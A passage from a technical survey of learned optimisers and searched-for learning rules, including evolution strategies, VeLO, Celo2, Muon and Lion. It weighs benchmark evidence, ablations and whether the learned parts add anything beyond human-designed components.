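Evolution strategies avoid the chain rule altogether. The program changes $\omega$ at random, runs the training and sees whether the loss went up or down. The version that most researchers use tries every random change $\epsilon_i$ in both directions:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\,\big[J(\omega+\epsilon_i) - J(\omega-\epsilon_i)\big], \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

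Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the changes. If adding $\epsilon_i$ gives a higher loss than subtracting it, that pair shifts the estimate towards $\epsilon_i$, and the outer loop moves in the opposite direction. On average, $\hat g$ equals the gradient of a blurred version of $J$, in which the value at each point is an average of $J$ over nearby points. The blurring removes jagged detail but keeps the overall slope.

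It may seem odd that random guesses can beat an exact gradient. Metz and colleagues explain it with a wide bowl covered in small ripples:

$$J(x) = 0.1\sin(xw/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1$$

At $x = 5$, the bowl has a slope of 0.1. If the ripples are narrow, with $w=1000$, their slope can reach 32, so the exact gradient comes almost entirely from them. But the ripples are only 0.1 high. If evolution strategies compare the points 4.7 and 5.3, the bowl accounts for a difference of 0.06 and the ripples for 0.2 at most. The estimated slope is then within 0.33 of 0.1, and averaging over many pairs reduces the error.

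This works only if the loss itself stays bounded. In the worked example at $a = 2.1$, the loss is in the tens of millions, so the estimate would be huge too.

*Understanding and correcting pathologies* computed the gradient both by the chain rule and by evolution strategies, and gave more weight to whichever had the lower variance at the time. The chain-rule gradient's variance was about five orders of magnitude smaller than that of evolution strategies at the start of meta-training, and about twenty orders larger at the end.

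Evolution strategies need little memory, and many computers can test different changes to $\omega$ at once. But each comparison takes two complete training runs, and the estimate gets noisier as $\omega$ gets longer. This may be one reason learned optimisers have stayed small.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Truncation would reduce the compute that evolution strategies need, since the program could update $\omega$ after every few steps, but it would also bring back the short-horizon bias. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) presents a way to truncate without this bias.

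The program trains $N$ copies of the inner network side by side and divides each run into short segments. In every segment, each copy gets a new random change to $\omega$. The copies are never reset between segments, and the program keeps a running total of the changes each one has had:

$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_k^{(i)}\, J_k^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_k^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j^{(i)}$$

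Here $J_k^{(i)}$ is the loss of copy $i$ in segment $k$, and $\xi_k^{(i)}$ is the sum of the changes made to that copy so far. Ordinary evolution strategies use only the latest change, $\epsilon_k^{(i)}$. If one copy's step size goes up by 0.01 in the first segment and down by 0.03 in the second, the ordinary method multiplies the second segment's loss by −0.03, while the persistent method multiplies it by −0.02.

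The running total matters because the loss in a late segment depends on everything that happened to the network before it. In the two-parameter example, a copy with a larger step size in the first segment has a higher loss there, and truncated evolution strategies count only that increase. The larger step size lowers the loss segments later, as $y$ gets closer to its minimum. Persistent evolution strategies still have the early change in the running total by then, so they attribute the lower loss to it.

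Vicol and colleagues tested both methods on a learned optimiser for a small image classifier, with runs of 1,000 steps cut into four-step segments. The persistent method reached lower losses and gave more consistent results across starting values of $\omega$.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the running total grows noisier as segments add up. When Vicol and colleagues cut the sequence into more segments in a test on a small text model, the variance fell at first and then rose steadily. Second, the estimate is strictly unbiased only if $\omega$ stays fixed for the whole run. The outer loop changes $\omega$ after every segment, which introduces a bias that small outer steps keep low.

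Persistent evolution strategies are still a standard choice. Moudgil and colleagues used them to meta-train Celo2 on four tasks with tiny images, updating $\omega$ every 50 steps. To vary the tasks, they multiplied each network's starting parameters by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. In the language-model test of the simpler version, leaving out this rescaling raised the loss from 3.81 to 4.42, a much larger effect than the magnitude output had.

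An unbiased gradient does not help much with parts of a run that meta-training rarely reaches. Moudgil and colleagues drew run lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps, with short runs more likely, so fewer than a quarter of runs went past step 1,000. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) address this by saving the state of a run at its lowest loss, just before it stalls or diverges, and starting some later runs from there. This alone made meta-training unstable, so they have the learned optimiser imitate AdamW or Muon at first, then gradually shift the meta-objective to the task loss. Human designs therefore provide the early training signal as well as many of the inputs.

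### What trained optimisers do inside

Researchers have to work out what rule a trained optimiser follows, because nobody wrote it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues meta-trained recurrent optimisers on four small problems, the largest a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters. The optimisers received only the gradient as input, so any behaviour resembling momentum had to come from meta-training.

Researchers froze a learned optimiser's memory at different moments and plotted the update it would make for each possible gradient. For plain gradient descent this plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens its ends.

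Near the end of a run, the learned optimisers' memory behaved almost exactly like classical momentum. In some cases its decay rate matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and the optimiser performed just as well as momentum did. All four optimisers limited the effect of large gradients to some extent. On two of the problems, the optimiser had also learned a learning-rate schedule, because its memory drifted along a fixed path even when the gradient was zero, and this drift changed the learning rate over time.

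Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found a mechanism they consider new. A series of large gradients pushes the optimiser's memory into a region where the line is flatter, which lowers the learning rate. Adam gets a similar effect by dividing by the typical gradient size. On the digit classifier, biases got lower learning rates than weights, and later layers got higher ones than earlier layers. These are only correlations, so the optimiser may have been responding to something else that differs between layers.

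*Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) later found behaviour less like Adam's. It looked at changes to a network's parameters that leave its output the same. For example, a classifier has a bias for each class, and adding the same number to every bias does not affect its probabilities, so the gradients of these biases always sum to zero. If the classifier gives three classes 60%, 30% and 10% and the second is correct, the gradients are 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent makes updates that also sum to zero. An optimiser such as Lion, which uses only the signs of its smoothed gradients, would turn these gradients into 1, −1 and 1, which sum to 1.

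Learned optimisers broke such balances too, by much more than Adam did. The largest violations nearly always came during the fast drop in loss at the start of training. When Sobotka and colleagues penalised the violations during meta-training, the optimisers became much worse. This suggests that being able to break these balances helps them, although the experiment does not explain how.

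## Do learned optimisers beat the ones people designed?

In published tests, the best learned optimisers of 2026 train language models better than AdamW and about as well as Muon. Much of this performance comes from parts that people designed, including Muon's central step. VeLO, an earlier attempt that took far more compute to train, relied more on learning. It did very well on small tasks like those in its meta-training but poorly on the largest tasks.

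### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to build one optimiser that would train any network without tuning. A program generated the meta-training tasks by picking a type of network, a dataset, a loss and a size for each. The types ranged from image classifiers and Transformers to other learned optimisers. The program also altered tasks, for example by lowering the numerical precision, to expose VeLO to a wider range of training behaviour. Because some tasks took over a thousand times as long as others, it picked quick ones more often.

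The main test used 83 other small tasks, each taking under an hour on one chip. Metz and colleagues ran VeLO once on each task for 10,000 steps and estimated how many steps Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates, would need to reach the same training loss. Adam needed more steps on every task, over four times as many on about half of them, and over 16 times as many on 14%. The researchers also tried NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, with 1,000 combinations of settings per task. VeLO beat the best combination on more than 85% of the tasks.

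The comparison with NAdamW is more informative than the one with Adam. VeLO takes the planned length of the run as an input and learned to shrink its steps near the end. The NAdamW search included a learning-rate schedule that also does this, whereas for Adam the researchers tuned only the learning rate. Both comparisons measure training in steps rather than time and use the training loss, although users mostly care about performance on new data.

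VeLO also did well on some larger tasks. On five of six workloads from a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons was developing, it matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs. But Metz and colleagues reported several failures too:

- **Large models.** VeLO fell behind on models above about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion, it did worse than an untuned human design, Adafactor, after the same number of steps, even though VeLO's steps each used four times as much data.
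- **Long runs.** Its results relative to other optimisers worsened as runs approached 200,000 steps. On one network that predicts the properties of materials, longer runs even gave worse results than shorter ones.
- **Continued training.** VeLO had only ever started from random parameters, and it struggled to continue a finished run.
- **Reinforcement learning.** In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

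A 100-million-parameter language model trained with VeLO also diverged in many runs until the researchers added a little weight decay, so VeLO had a setting to tune after all. Few of the meta-training tasks used models even 5% as large as those on which VeLO began to fail.

### The retest

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested VeLO on four of the MLCommons workloads: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying ImageNet photographs and predicting properties of molecules. It compared VeLO with five human-designed optimisers at default settings, measuring how long each optimiser took to reach a target and what loss it reached after a fixed number of steps.

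They rejected the claim that VeLO has no settings to tune, because its results depend heavily on the planned run length. VeLO missed the training target for advertisements when the length was set to the full time limit, but reached it when the length was set 25% shorter. The opposite happened for molecules. The objection is fair, although the usual learning-rate schedules for Adam and AdamW also need a planned length.

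VeLO did not consistently reach a lower loss either. On the molecule task, it had the lowest training loss of the six optimisers but the highest loss on held-out data. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice that of the best of the other optimisers, but its held-out loss was the lowest.

Rezk and colleagues also concluded that VeLO does not train faster, but their results are more favourable to it than that conclusion suggests. Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit and VeLO reached only one. On held-out data, VeLO reached three of the four targets, NAdamW two and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO overfits less because its steps take longer, so it completes fewer of them. They may be right, but a user would still have got a better model from VeLO.

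Tuning the rival optimisers changes the result again. Within the time limit on ImageNet, VeLO reached 72.9% accuracy on held-out images and NAdamW reached 71.4% at default settings, but a run with tuned settings reached 77.5%. VeLO's advantage was therefore most reliable for people who cannot do any tuning.

### Training against the clock

The MLCommons benchmark became AlgoPerf. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, the 2023 paper that introduced it, argues that progress on training algorithms had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare them. AlgoPerf fixes the hardware, networks and data, and measures how long a training algorithm takes to reach a set quality on held-out data. A run that doesn't reach the target within the time limit counts as infinitely slow. The overall score reflects how often an algorithm comes close to the fastest time across the workloads,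 and an algorithm that was fastest on all of them would score 1.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first contest, which drew 18 entries and had two sets of rules. Under one, each entry could try five settings per workload, and the fastest counted. The winner was Distributed Shampoo, a human design that, like Muon, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It trained about 28% faster on average than a NAdamW baseline. Under the other rules, entries had to work without outside tuning, as VeLO was meant to. Schedule-Free AdamW won, training about 8% faster than its baseline. It replaces the learning-rate schedule with a running average of the parameters, so the length of the run doesn't have to be set in advance.

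*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes a new round without outside tuning, with nine workloads and 13 entries. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. An entry that was in effect well-tuned AdamW came second, and Muon came sixth. None of the 13 used a neural network as its update rule. The closest was Lion, a short formula that a search program found, which came eleventh.

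This round also showed how much an optimiser's rank depends on tuning. The researchers tried 100 settings each for Muon and NAdamW. Muon was on average about 30% faster than NAdamW with the best setting for each workload, but about 6% slower with one setting for all nine. The same choice can easily change the result of a comparison between a learned optimiser and a human design.

### What Muon does

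Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024. AdamW evens out the step sizes of individual parameters, while Muon treats a weight matrix as a unit. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a certain strength, called its singular value. In a typical gradient a few patterns are much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary step changes the network mostly along those few. Muon takes the running average of the gradient, $M$, and makes all the strengths roughly equal:

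$$M = U S V^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad O = U V^{\top} = M\,(M^{\top}M)^{-1/2}$$

Here $U$ and $V$ hold the patterns, $S$ holds their strengths, and the step follows $O$. Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplications. It divides $M$ by its overall size to get $X$ and then repeats this update five times:

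$$X \leftarrow aX + X\big(b\,X^{\top}X + c\,(X^{\top}X)^2\big)$$

The usual constants are $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. The update leaves the patterns alone and changes each strength $s$ to $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. Suppose a matrix has one pattern of strength 4 and one of strength 0.2:

| | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| After dividing by overall size | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Round 1 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
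| Round 2 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Round 3 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Round 4 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| Round 5 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The strong pattern began 20 times as strong as the weak one, and after five rounds they are nearly equal. The constants make weak patterns grow fast, but they also keep the patterns' strengths from settling at exactly 1. Biases and embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) get AdamW's update instead.

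The typical size of an entry in $O$ depends on the shape of the matrix, which matters for the learned optimisers below. Without a correction, large matrices would get smaller changes per weight. PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, offers a version of Muon that corrects for this by multiplying the step by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$ for a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns. This brings the entries to about the size of AdamW's, so users can keep the learning rate they had tuned for AdamW.

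### Leaving more to people

After VeLO, researchers mostly used far less meta-training and relied more on human theory. µLO, which Benjamin Thérien and colleagues published in 2024, helps learned optimisers work on networks wider than those they were meta-trained on. If a layer becomes four times as wide, each unit in the next layer adds up four times as many inputs. If every weight still moves by the same amount, that sum can shift about four times as far, so an update that was safe in the narrow network may be too large for the wide one. µLO uses µP, a set of scaling rules that people had derived for this problem. The rules shrink the updates and adjust the starting weights as layers get wider, so that a learned optimiser meta-trained on narrow networks causes changes of about the same size in wide ones.

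*Celo* (2025) reduced the compute needed to meta-train a learned optimiser. The optimiser beat tuned human designs on a range of tasks, but it failed to transfer to large ones. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this failure to its learned schedule for the step size, so their next version, Celo2, lets the user set the step size.

For each weight matrix, Celo2 does the following at every training step:

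1. It updates the running averages from which it builds its inputs.
2. It divides each kind of input by that input's typical size across the matrix.
3. It feeds each weight's inputs to the same small network, which has two layers of eight units and gives one number per weight.
4. It arranges these numbers in a matrix $D$ and orthogonalises it with five Newton–Schulz rounds.
5. It divides the result by its root mean square (RMS), so that a typical entry has size 1.
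6. It applies the learning rate $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$, which the user sets:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\mathrm{NS}_5(D)}{\mathrm{rms}\big(\mathrm{NS}_5(D)\big)} - \eta\lambda W$$

Only the network in step 3 is learned. Like Muon, Celo2 gives biases and embeddings to AdamW.

### How good the evidence for Celo2 is

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 for a few GPU-hours on classifiers of 8×8-pixel images, then used it to train language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The largest is about a million times the size of the classifiers. Celo2 stayed stable and reached a lower final loss than AdamW and VeLO on all three. On a Vision Transformer (a Transformer for images), it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. On three Atari games, it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

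This is impressive transfer for a network with so little meta-training, but it is weaker evidence that Celo2 is a better optimiser. VeLO ran without tuning, as its developers intended, while Celo2 used the best of seven learning rates and three weight decay values. VeLO's developers had also reported that it fails at this scale, so beating it there adds little evidence.

The researchers tuned AdamW extensively, including with learning rates from earlier work that had searched more widely. But they used a decay rate of 0.999 for its average of squared gradients, and 0.95 for the corresponding average in Celo2. They call 0.95 the standard choice for recent language models. Switching from 0.999 to 0.95 had cut the loss of a simpler version of Celo2 from 3.893 to 3.812 on the smallest model. AdamW might well have benefited from the same change.

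The largest run also used only about 10 tokens of text per parameter, half the usual recommendation of 20, because compute was limited. An optimiser that leads at that point might not lead after a full run. Celo2's steps also take about 1.3 times as long as AdamW's because of the orthogonalisation, and it stores four running averages per weight, compared with two for AdamW.

### What the learned part adds

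Muon is the natural control for Celo2. Moudgil and colleagues made a variant of Celo2 that multiplies its normalised step by 0.2, as the adjusted Muon does. This variant differs from the adjusted Muon only in that it orthogonalises the output of its network instead of the running average of the gradient.

| Optimiser, 124-million-parameter model | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2 with the factor of 0.2 | 3.35588 |
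| Muon | 3.35636 |
| Celo2 as published | 3.36785 |

Replacing the running average with a learned network lowered the loss by 0.0005 nats. That is much less than the 0.0036-nat spread Sengupta found between repeated runs of a small language model, so this is a tie. The factor of 0.2, which people chose, changed the loss 25 times as much as the learned network did. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but its advantage had nearly vanished by the end.

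Muon's learning rate may also have been tuned slightly less well. The listed values jump from 0.01, which worked best, to 0.215. If the list is printed correctly, a better value could lie in between.

One would also expect a tie if the network had learned very little. Its inputs include running averages of the gradient, and if it simply passed on one of them, Celo2 would be very close to Muon. Nobody has reported what the network computes, so it may be doing something more interesting that works equally well.

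The ablations, in which the researchers remove or change one part at a time, also suggest that the human choices matter. They used the simpler version, which has no orthogonalisation, on the 30-million-parameter language model. Removing the RMS normalisation raised the loss from 3.81 to 3.96. Making the learned network larger did not help, with losses of 3.86 at 16 units per layer and 3.87 at 32. A network with four units did much worse, at 4.13, so the network does have to learn something that four units cannot easily express.

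One result suggests that learning adds something to the borrowed parts. Applying orthogonalisation to a learned optimiser after meta-training helped, but including it during meta-training helped more. The network seems to adapt its output to the orthogonalisation that follows.

These experiments also qualify the claim that Celo2 learned from tiny images alone. The network never saw text during meta-training, but people chose its size, decay rate and form by checking which version trained a language model best.

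### ELO against Muon

Huang and colleagues kept Celo2's design but meta-trained it with ELO, their method of saved runs and early imitation. Muon was the best optimiser for Celo2 to imitate. The resulting optimiser, ELO-Celo2, had a lower final loss than tuned AdamW and tuned Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it improved on the original Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss.

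This is the best result so far for a learned optimiser against Muon. ELO-Celo2 won on two models and lost on the third, perhaps because only the first two had guided its design. Huang and colleagues picked the teacher by its results on the 30-million-parameter model. They picked another important setting, how often meta-training resumes from a saved run, by its results on the 124-million-parameter model. The loss may also be due to scale, which is the explanation they give. They write that their learned optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong human designs, and they suggest adding µP.

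They also trained image classifiers on ImageNet, choosing the best data augmentation (random distortion of the training images) for each optimiser. The plain learned optimiser in the table has no orthogonalisation.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Plain learned optimiser | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Plain learned optimiser with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
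| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The gains over AdamW on the Vision Transformer are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. On ResNet-50, the best learned optimiser leads by only 0.3 points. Because the comparison omits Muon, it is unclear from the table whether Celo2's lead comes from the learned network or from orthogonalisation. Results for the plain optimiser, which does not use Muon's orthogonalisation step, only partly answer this. With ELO, it beat AdamW by about a point on the Vision Transformer but lost by nearly two points on ResNet-50, and it had imitated a human design early on.

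### A learned rule without orthogonalisation

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) introduces a learned optimiser that does not borrow from Muon. It stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time: the latest step, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. A network sets how much weight each average gets in the next update. Groups of up to 256 parameters share the same weights, so the network has far fewer weights to compute than if it handled every parameter separately.

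After meta-training on four small networks, the optimiser beat Adam on two small language models, on a Vision Transformer and on average across nine graph-network tests. But the other optimisers all ran at default settings. On the small GPT-style model, the loss was 4.250 against 4.268 for Adam, and a better learning rate for Adam could easily close that gap. Each step on that model also took 2.3 times as long as Adam's.

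The gain was much larger on the other language model, a small version of BERT, which predicts hidden words in a text. The loss was 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. This gain depended on a long history. When Choi and colleagues limited the history to 63 steps, the loss rose to 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's. The full history took up 301 megabytes, compared with 35 for Adam's running averages.

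## Can a search find new learning rules that people can read?

Some searches return a formula or a short program instead of a network like Celo2's, so people can check the rule, simplify it and copy it into their own code. These searches have found several usable learning rules, mostly by recombining existing parts. The best known, Lion, saves memory but trains language models only about as fast as AdamW. The discovered rule with the strongest results is for reinforcement learning, but it is a neural network, so people can read it only indirectly.

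### Formulas from a controller

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, took the controller from architecture search and had it write update rules. For each rule, the controller picks two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, a function $u$ to apply to each, and a way $b$ to combine the results:

$$\Delta w = \lambda\, b\big(u_1(x_1),\, u_2(x_2)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The inputs include the gradient $g$, its running average $m$, the signs of both, and Adam's complete step. The result can be an input to another round, so rules can grow longer. The program trained a small image classifier with each rule for five epochs and used the classifier's accuracy as the reward.

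Many of the rules contained $\operatorname{sign}(g)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(m)$, which is 1 if the latest gradient points the same way as its recent average and −1 if it doesn't. Bello and colleagues named two simple families after it:

$$\text{PowerSign:}\;\; e^{\operatorname{sign}(g)\operatorname{sign}(m)}\, g \qquad\qquad \text{AddSign:}\;\; \big(1+\operatorname{sign}(g)\operatorname{sign}(m)\big)\, g$$

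PowerSign multiplies the gradient by about 2.7 when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and by about 0.37 when their signs differ. AddSign doubles the gradient when the signs agree and leaves the parameter unchanged when they differ. The formulas were new, but Rprop, a human design from the early 1990s, had already used the same idea, taking longer steps for parameters whose gradients kept the same sign.

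The results were mixed. A version of PowerSign raised a small NASNet's ImageNet accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9%, and PowerSign gave a translation model a BLEU score half a point higher than Adam did. On Penn Treebank it did worse than Adam, with a perplexity of 64.8 against 63.3. Six years later, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, tuned both rules on two Vision Transformers, and both scored 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than AdamW.

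### Programs from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave the search far less to start from. Each candidate is a program with three parts: one sets up the memory, one makes a prediction, and one changes the memory after receiving the right answer. The 65 available operations are the kind people learn by the end of high school and include no gradients or network layers. Evolution starts from empty programs and inserts, deletes or changes lines.

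Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Real and colleagues fixed the program length and allowed only the necessary operations, yet only about one random program in ten million fit a linear relationship better than a hand-written program did. On nonlinear data, random search found no solutions but evolution did, so the search strategy mattered much more here than it had in DARTS's space of cells.

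In the best-known result, a search rediscovered gradient descent on a two-layer network. The training data came from random two-layer networks. When the search used only one network, the evolved program stored that network's weights. With up to 100 networks, the program had to learn new weights each time, and evolution produced code that computes the error, passes it back through the second layer and updates both layers. The learning part is only eight lines long, and a reader can see that one line is slightly wrong. The correct update for the second layer depends on how strongly each hidden unit responded, but the evolved code uses only whether the unit was on, and the network still learns. People had also narrowed this search by fixing the program's length and allowing only operations that a two-layer network needs.

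A freer search evolved programs to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total compute. The evolved program added noise to the images, scaled every gradient to the same length, and made its final predictions with the sum of its weights over all of training. Researchers already knew all of these techniques. The closest to a new technique came from searches on all ten classes, where 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weight matrix. None of 30 control runs did so, and Real and colleagues could not explain why it helped. The programs could not express convolutions, so none came close to a modern image classifier.

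### The program that became Lion

Chen and colleagues searched only for the optimiser, supplied the gradient, and started from AdamW instead of an empty program. Regularised evolution then changed the code line by line, using 45 mathematical functions. Each test trained a small model for less than 20 minutes on one chip.

They also ran the controls that many early papers on architecture search had left out. A random search of two million programs found nothing close to AdamW. A search that could change only AdamW's constants did clearly worse than the full search, even with four times the compute, so the new code must have contributed something that tuning could not.

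Programs that did well on small tasks often failed on larger ones. To filter these out, Chen and colleagues tested the best programs on a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline went on to one a hundred times larger. Near the end of a search, about 70% of the lines in a typical program had no effect on its output, and software removed them automatically. What remained of the winning program included these steps:

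$$m \leftarrow 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v \qquad v \leftarrow -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m \qquad \text{update} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}}$$

People finished the simplification. Dividing $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2}$ leaves only its sign. They deleted a hyperbolic cosine because the next step overwrote its result. They also deleted an arcsine and a limit on the gradient after finding that this did not worsen the results.

Substituting the first average into the second gives a single running average, $v \leftarrow 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$, which reaches back about 330 steps. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1. This changed 0.997 to 0.99 and shortened the reach to about 100 steps, so the final rule is partly a human design.

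### Lion beside AdamW

The finished rule takes three short lines:

$$u_t = \operatorname{sign}\big(0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t\big)$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,u_t - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t \qquad\qquad m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

| | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Step, before weight decay | $\eta\,\hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$ | $\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t)$ |
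| Size of the step | about $\eta$ for steady gradients, less for noisy ones | always $\eta$ |
| Running averages stored per parameter | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the running average for one parameter is 0.02. If the next gradient is −0.1, the mixture is $0.018 - 0.010 = 0.008$, and Lion keeps moving the parameter in the same direction. If the gradient is −0.3, the mixture is −0.012 and Lion reverses direction. To reverse the step, a single opposing gradient has to be more than nine times as large as the average.

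Lion does not shorten its steps when gradients are noisy, so it needs a lower learning rate than AdamW, often a tenth as high. It then needs a larger $\lambda$ to keep the same amount of weight decay.

Human-designed optimisers such as signSGD already used only the sign. The new part is the pair of rates, which gives the latest gradient a weight of 10% in the step but only 1% in the memory. When Chen and colleagues used one rate for both, a small Vision Transformer's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%.

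### Lion's claims and later tests

Lion's memory saving is easy to confirm from its formula. One Vision Transformer needed at least 16 TPUs with AdamW but fit on 8 with Lion, and training steps were usually 2–15% faster with Lion.

The gains in quality varied more. On ImageNet, Lion raised the accuracy of a larger Vision Transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%, but only from 80.1% to 80.8% when training used strong image distortions. Chen and colleagues also claimed that Lion saved up to 5× in compute for pre-training on a very large image collection, but that figure comes from one of three test sets, and the saving on the other two was about 3×. On language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, Lion's loss was no lower than Adafactor's, although its average benchmark scores were slightly higher. Google has used Lion in its model for predicting clicks on search advertisements.

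In other researchers' tests, Lion mostly performs about as well as AdamW on language models. *Sophia* (2023), which introduces a rival optimiser, reports losses of 2.924 for Lion and 2.921 for AdamW on a small GPT-2 model, and 2.678 and 2.691 on a medium one. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser equally and found that all those that treat each parameter separately, including Lion, trained about as fast as AdamW. Lion is also not always a simple replacement; *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports numerical failures on BERT after swapping it in.

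Some of the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of data used to compute each gradient. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found that Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but improved greatly with batches eight times as large, where it beat AdamW in short runs. This makes sense, because a small batch gives a noisy gradient whose sign is often wrong.

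Chen and colleagues' list of functions was also too limited to express whole-matrix methods such as Shampoo. People have since found larger gains with such methods. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) report in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters.

Because Lion is short, people can also build on it. *OLion* (2026) combines Lion's sign step with Muon's orthogonalisation, and had a lower loss than Lion, Muon and AdamW on models of up to 7 billion parameters. AdamW and Muon mostly ran at default settings, so that lead may shrink when they are tuned, as Lion's did.

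### A rule for learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program (the player) learns from the rewards it receives in an environment such as a video game. Its learning rule determines what the player predicts and how its choices change. With human-designed rules, the player usually predicts its total future reward, and this prediction serves the same purpose as the baseline in REINFORCE.

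*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule from Google DeepMind, published in *Nature*, that leaves both decisions open. Besides its action probabilities, the player outputs predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, reads the player's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the player should have produced. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compares the meta-network to a teacher. Suppose a player gives left and right 50% each, goes right and later receives a reward. The meta-network might output targets of 30% for left and 70% for right, and gradient descent would then adjust the player's network to bring its outputs closer to them.

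The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its first targets are useless. DeepMind used this one network to train a large population of players, each in its own environment, and then improved it with a meta-gradient based on how well they played. Learned optimisers are also meta-trained with a meta-gradient, but they produce the steps towards a target, while this network produces the targets themselves.

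Disco57, the first version, was learned from 57 Atari games. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score on those games as 13.86, better than any earlier human-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on the usual scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. It is a very strong score, but the same games were used to develop the rule.

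The better evidence comes from environments that were not used to discover the rule. DeepMind tested Disco57 on ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels), DMLab-30 (three-dimensional tasks), Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). Oh and colleagues report that their rules beat or competed with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, but do not claim a win on every one.

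A second version, Disco103, was stronger than Disco57. Its training added ProcGen and DMLab-30, which left Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban as unseen tests. Oh and colleagues found that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. Adding environments usually adds experience too, so comparing the two versions does not show how much diversity helps by itself. An earlier rule, LPG, was learned on much simpler tasks such as grid worlds. It transferred to Atari but did not rival the best human designs there.

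People also had to build all 103 environments. Gaspard tried to replace them with sixteen random neural networks acting as environments, but it is still unclear whether longer training could make a rule found this way competitive.

### How far people can read it

DeepMind has released the code and Disco103's parameters, so anyone can run the rule, but nobody can write it as an equation. Oh and colleagues found that the player's extra predictions carry information about what will happen a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how uncertain the player's choices will be. This shows what the player tracks under the rule, but not how the meta-network turns that information into targets.

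Researchers can sometimes get a formula out of a network by having the network learn only part of an algorithm. In 2022, researchers kept a human-designed framework that includes PPO, a standard algorithm, and trained a network to serve as one part of it. They then studied the network and wrote a formula based on it. The formula matched the best results on simulated robots.

### A loss function from a language model

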